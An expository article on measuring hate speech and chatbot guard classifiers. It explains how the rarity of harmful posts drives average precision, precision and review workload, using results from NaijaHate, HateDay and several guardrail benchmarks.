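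The formula assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same on real traffic. That is doubtful for a corpus collected by keyword, because its hateful and harmless posts both differ from those in real traffic.

### Average precision

B's precision and recall describe one cut-off. The recent tests on ordinary tweets mostly use average precision, which summarises performance across all cut-offs. The classifier ranks the posts from most to least likely to be hateful. Precision is calculated at each hateful post for the list down to that point, and average precision is the mean of these values.

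Suppose a classifier ranks ten posts and puts the three hateful ones in places 1, 3 and 6. The precisions at those places are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision is 0.72. If ten similar posts take the place of each harmless one in the ranking, the hateful posts move to places 1, 12 and 33, and the average precision drops to 0.42. The area under the ROC curve, which is the share of hateful-harmless pairs that the classifier ranks in the right order, is 0.81 in both cases.

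A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, because any stretch of the list contains hateful posts at roughly the overall rate. Chance level is therefore about 30% for the ten posts and 4% for the longer list.

### Searching random tweets with old classifiers

Random samples contain so little hate speech that finding enough examples by labelling them is expensive. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) tried a cheaper method called pooling, which search engine researchers have long used to find relevant documents. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing hate speech datasets and ran them all on a large random sample of tweets. A tweet entered the pool if any model's score for it passed a threshold. The team then drew 4,999 tweets at random from the pool,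 and three paid workers labelled each one.

About 14% of the tweets were hateful. Since the team had not filtered by keyword, some of these contained none of the slurs and swear words on the lists Founta and colleagues had used. Such tweets made up 12.7% of the hateful ones, against 9.4% in Founta's corpus and zero in corpora that consist only of keyword matches. Rahman and colleagues report the first two figures as a "relative coverage" of 14.6% and 10.4%, because they divide by the number of hateful tweets that do contain a listed word.

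They then tested three models, including BERT, on a fifth of the new data, and split the results by whether a tweet contained a listed word. BERT did best:

| Test tweets | Hateful | Recall on hate | False-alarm rate | Precision on hate | F1 on hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 119 of 637 | 55% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Without a listed word | 15 of 309 | 27% | 4% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

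Lower prevalence alone could account for the whole drop in F1 that Rahman and colleagues take as evidence that classifiers struggle with hate that lacks the familiar words. Hate makes up 18.7% of the tweets with a listed word and 4.9% of the others. If BERT had kept its recall and false-alarm rate from the first group, its F1 on the second would have been 0.22. Balanced accuracy, which prevalence does not affect, falls from 0.69 to 0.61. BERT's recall also halved, but the second group had only 15 hateful tweets, of which it found 4, so the evidence for worse detection is weak.

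A pooled sample still contains several times as much hate as ordinary Twitter, and it leaves out hate that none of the old models flags. The labels are also uncertain, because the three workers' raw agreement was 72% and their kappa was only 0.16.

### 49 hateful tweets in 30,000

For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues drew a random sample from 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. They recruited four annotators, one from each of the country's four largest ethnic groups, and had three of them judge each sampled tweet.

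The training data came from two searches. The first drew 1,607 tweets using hate-related keywords and the names of communities often targeted. The second added 2,405 tweets in rounds, each time labelling some of the tweets that the current classifier scored as most likely to be hateful. About 28% of the combined set is hateful, calculated from the published shares.

The team tested classifiers on three sets of tweets: a held-out tenth of that training data, 1,965 tweets to which the models under test had given high scores, and 29,999 random tweets. Only 49 of the random tweets were hateful, or 0.16%. These are some of the average precisions, in percent:

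| Model | Held-out tweets (about 28% hateful) | Top-scored tweets (50% hateful) | Random tweets (0.16% hateful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTaV3, trained on NaijaHate | 29.2 | 49.6 | 0.2 |
| XLM-T, trained on American posts | – | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5, without training examples | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-T, trained on NaijaHate | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
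| NaijaXLM-T, trained on NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |

The mDeBERTaV3 row shows chance performance. The model apparently learned nothing, and its scores match the prevalence in each column. A reader who saw only its 49.6% on the top-scored tweets might think it was half as good as a perfect model.

XLM-T and NaijaXLM-T both start from XLM-R, a multilingual language model. XLM-T was trained further on tweets in many languages, and NaijaXLM-T on the 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. On random tweets, even NaijaXLM-T had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 0.5, and its best F1 was 0.395. Averaged over the models, average precision was 73.75% on the held-out tweets, 81.88% on the top-scored ones and 20.92% on the random ones.

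A keyword search would have missed about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample, because they contained none of the search words. In the keyword-based training set, 7.5% of the hateful tweets contained none of them.

Because automatic removal would delete too many harmless tweets, Tonneau and colleagues worked out what it would take for people to review the flagged tweets. The share they have to read is:

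share reviewed = prevalence × recall / precision

Reading the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would catch 60% of the hate, and reading the top 10% would catch 76%. Nigerian Twitter had about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so reading 1% would mean reading 9,200 tweets a day, about 900 of them hateful. Reading 10% would add another 82,800 tweets a day, of which about 240, or one in 345, would be hateful.

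All these figures rest on 49 tweets, as Tonneau and colleagues stress. Each tweet changes recall by about two points, and the 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Twitter may also have removed some hateful tweets before the team collected its data, which would make the true prevalence higher.

### A day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The twelve samples each contained 20,000 random tweets, 240,000 in all, posted on 21 September 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful. The rate was 0.4% in the English sample and much higher in the Indian sample.

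They tested publicly available detectors on these tweets and on two more familiar kinds of data. One was a set of academic hate speech datasets. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had found 75 of these in the same eight languages, 29 of them in English. According to *NaijaHate*, 31% of the posts in the English datasets are hateful.

Functional tests use short sentences, each written to check one ability of a classifier. *HateCheck* (2020), the original English set, has 18 tests for different expressions of hate and 11 for harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants". It contains 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful, according to *Learning from the Worst* (2020).

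Mean average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. At 0.7% prevalence, at most one reviewed tweet in 18 would be hateful. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public models are unsuitable for automatic moderation and that high removal rates require a lot of human work.

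The samples contain between 31 and 430 hateful tweets each, so the results for single languages and countries are much less certain than the averages. If a model finds 25 of 31 hateful tweets, for example, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 64% to 91%. The Indian sample has 430 hateful tweets out of 20,000, or 2.15%, but the paper gives the rate as 1.7%. The paper also gives two values, 58.9 and 52.9, for Perspective's average precision on English academic data. All the tweets come from one platform on one day, so a news event could have affected the amount and kind of hate.

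### How much of the fall is arithmetic?

The average precision of 9.4% on *HateDay* is about 13 times chance level, while the 40% on academic datasets is only 1.3 times chance if 31% of their posts are hateful. The two scores alone therefore don't show that the models recognise hate less well in random tweets.

The review figures in *NaijaHate* allow a fairer comparison, assuming they describe NaijaXLM-T. At the cut-off that flags 1% of random tweets, the classifier finds 60% of hateful tweets and flags 0.9% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 10%. On a test set with 28% hate, the same two rates would give a precision of 96%.

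The cut-off that flags 10% of tweets gives a second point on the curve. The two points imply that this ranking's average precision at 28% prevalence would be between 0.70 and 0.94, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. The measured value on the held-out tweets was 0.83. The drop from 83% to 34% is therefore about what one would expect if the classifier ranked random tweets as well as held-out ones and the only difference was that hate was rarer.

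*HateDay* requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Suppose the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width. An average precision of 9.4% at 0.7% prevalence then puts the curves about one and a half standard deviations apart, for an ROC area of about 0.86. The same ranking ability would earn these scores on the other test sets:

| Test data | Hateful | Average precision at chance | Expected from the bell curves | Measured |
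|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Academic datasets | 31% | 31% | about 76% | 40% |
| Functional tests | 69% | 69% | about 93% | 87.2% |

By this estimate, the lower rate of hate among random tweets accounts for more than the whole fall, because the models ranked random tweets better than they ranked the academic data. This is plausible because researchers found many of the harmless posts in academic datasets by searching for slurs, which makes those posts harder to tell from hate than most ordinary tweets.

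The estimate is rough because it applies the English shares of hate to every language and treats an average over many models and languages as one classifier. But the bell curves would still explain the whole fall as long as the academic datasets contained at least about 7% hate.

Testing models on the same tweets keeps prevalence constant, so a lower average precision reflects worse detection. On random Nigerian tweets, XLM-T had an average precision of 22.5% after training on *NaijaHate* and 0.6% after training on American posts. The version trained on American posts had scored 84.2% on held-out data from its own dataset. One reason for the drop is that a common Hausa greeting contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in the United States, and this version gave tweets containing the greeting very high hate scores.

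In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues also report that models confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones, and that academic datasets often concentrate on different groups from those attacked most on Twitter. Confusing offensive and hateful tweets greatly lowers precision when hate is much the rarer of the two. In the random Nigerian tweets, offensive posts outnumber hateful ones by about ten to one, so a classifier that flagged all the abuse but could not distinguish the two kinds would have a precision on hate of about 9%.

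Moderators have to deal with the low precision whatever its cause, but the cause matters to researchers. Better training data can teach a model Nigerian vocabulary, while no change to the model can affect how rare hateful posts are.

### ROC area or average precision?

Many researchers hold that average precision is a better measure than ROC area when classes are imbalanced. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the usual argument in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive examples with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones, drawing the scores from the same distributions each time. The ROC curves did not change, but at the point where one classifier found half the positives, its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and its precision fell from about 75% to 25%.

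They also re-tested programs that search genomes for a kind of small RNA gene. One test set, from a roundworm, had 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates:

| Program | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| Chance level | 0.5 | 0.008 |

RNAmicro looks like a good program by ROC area, but most of the predictions a biologist followed up would be false. Which program is best also depends on which of the two measures is used.

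McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

Their mathematical argument starts by writing both measures as averages over the positive examples. For each hateful post, set the threshold at that post's score. Then:

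ROC area = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

average precision = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-alarm rate / share of all posts flagged)

Apart from the fixed prevalence, average precision differs from ROC area only in dividing by the share of posts flagged. That share is small at the top of the ranking, so a false alarm there lowers average precision more than one further down, while ROC area counts every false alarm equally.

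In the earlier example of ten posts, the hateful ones are in places 1, 3 and 6. Swapping the posts in places 2 and 3 raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, while swapping those in places 5 and 6 raises it only to 0.76. Either swap raises ROC area from 0.81 to 0.86. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter most, and that class imbalance does not settle it.

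They recommend average precision for tasks like search, where people act only on the top of a ranked list and false alarms are a serious problem. They recommend ROC area when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, or when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

They also warn that average precision can favour groups with more positive examples. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, they repeatedly made small changes to a ranking to raise the overall score. When that score was average precision, the improvements went mainly to the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ROC area of the 1% group fell. When it was ROC area, both groups improved together. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and the bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference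 in rates.

That warning matters for hate speech because the rate in the Indian *HateDay* sample was at least four times the rate in the English sample. A company that chose a model by its average precision on tweets pooled from all countries would risk improving detection mostly where hate is common.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier focus on what readers will expect from a published score, and a ROC area of 0.89 does lead readers to expect too few false alarms. McDermott and colleagues focus on choosing between two models, where the size of the score doesn't matter as long as the better model scores higher.

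For a moderation team, the choice of metric depends on how far down the list it can read. A team that reads only the top 1% of tweets has good reason to use average precision. A team that wants to catch most of the hate has to read much further, and changes in the ranking there barely affect average precision. If a better model moved the 38th of the 49 hateful Nigerian tweets from place 3,000 to place 1,500, the team would reach it after half the reading, but average precision would rise by less than a tenth of a point. *NaijaHate* also reports recall at the number of posts the team can read, which directly measures how much of the hate the team would catch.

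### Classifiers that moderate chatbots

Developers now use similar classifiers, called guard models or guardrails, to screen chatbot prompts and responses. Researchers assemble the test sets for these classifiers and choose the share of harmful examples. XSTest, for instance, contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words such as "kill", and 200 unsafe ones, so 44% of its prompts are unsafe.

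*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that covers many fields, reports recall, the false-alarm rate and F1. It omits average precision because several commercial guards return a verdict without a score. Readers can use recall and the false-alarm rate to compute precision at any prevalence, but the F1 applies only to the benchmark's own mix of harmful and harmless text.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) gives both rates for medical questions. Two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, each blocked over 98% of the harmful questions. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 64 harmless clinical questions, or 6.4%, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. The true share of harmful questions is unknown, so the table shows the precision at three possible shares, including the 0.7% that *HateDay* found for hate on Twitter. It assumes a recall of 98%:

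| Guard | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% harmful | Precision at 0.7% harmful | Precision at 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.4% | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| ShieldGemma | 1.3% | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have almost the same precision on a balanced test set. When 0.7% of questions are harmful, nine out of ten of those Llama Guard 3 blocks are harmless, compared with about two out of three for ShieldGemma.

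Some evaluations measure false alarms separately, on sets of harmless prompts only. The guard in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) passed more than 98.5% of prompts on average across seven such sets. The version built on Llama passed every programming and mathematics prompt but only 94.7% of the general instructions in the Alpaca set. If 0.7% of prompts were harmful and the guard caught them all, its precision would be 0.37 at the average false-alarm rate of 1.2% and 0.12 at the Alpaca rate of 5.3%. Precision therefore depends on the mix of harmless prompts as well as the share of harmful ones.

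A test can also overstate the false alarm rate. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Those prompts are designed to sound dangerous, so the rate on ordinary questions is probably lower.

Averaging scores over several datasets raises the older question of how to weight them. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a small guard model that checks chatbot answers averages 77.31, ahead of two larger models at 77.14 and 76.56. It leads on the two largest text datasets, which hold about two thirds of the text answers, while the other two models lead narrowly on the three smaller ones. If the average weights datasets by size, the models' ranking depends on how many answers each dataset contains.

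None of these scores comes from a random sample of chatbot traffic, and such a sample would need to be large. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful medical questions, with almost no false alarms. Even if it had raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 0.7% prevalence, its precision would be 52% with that rate and 100% with a rate of zero, and a test of that size could not distinguish the two.

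Label errors would also matter more in a random sample. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined the prompts labelled harmful that its guard had missed in one benchmark and found personal accounts of accidents, sports injuries and past self-harm, which may not be harmful. If annotators wrongly label 0.3% of harmless prompts as harmful, the effect on recall in a balanced test set is negligible. But in a random sample where 0.7% of prompts are truly harmful, about 30% of the prompts labelled harmful would be mistakes, and a guard that made no errors would have a measured recall of about 70%.
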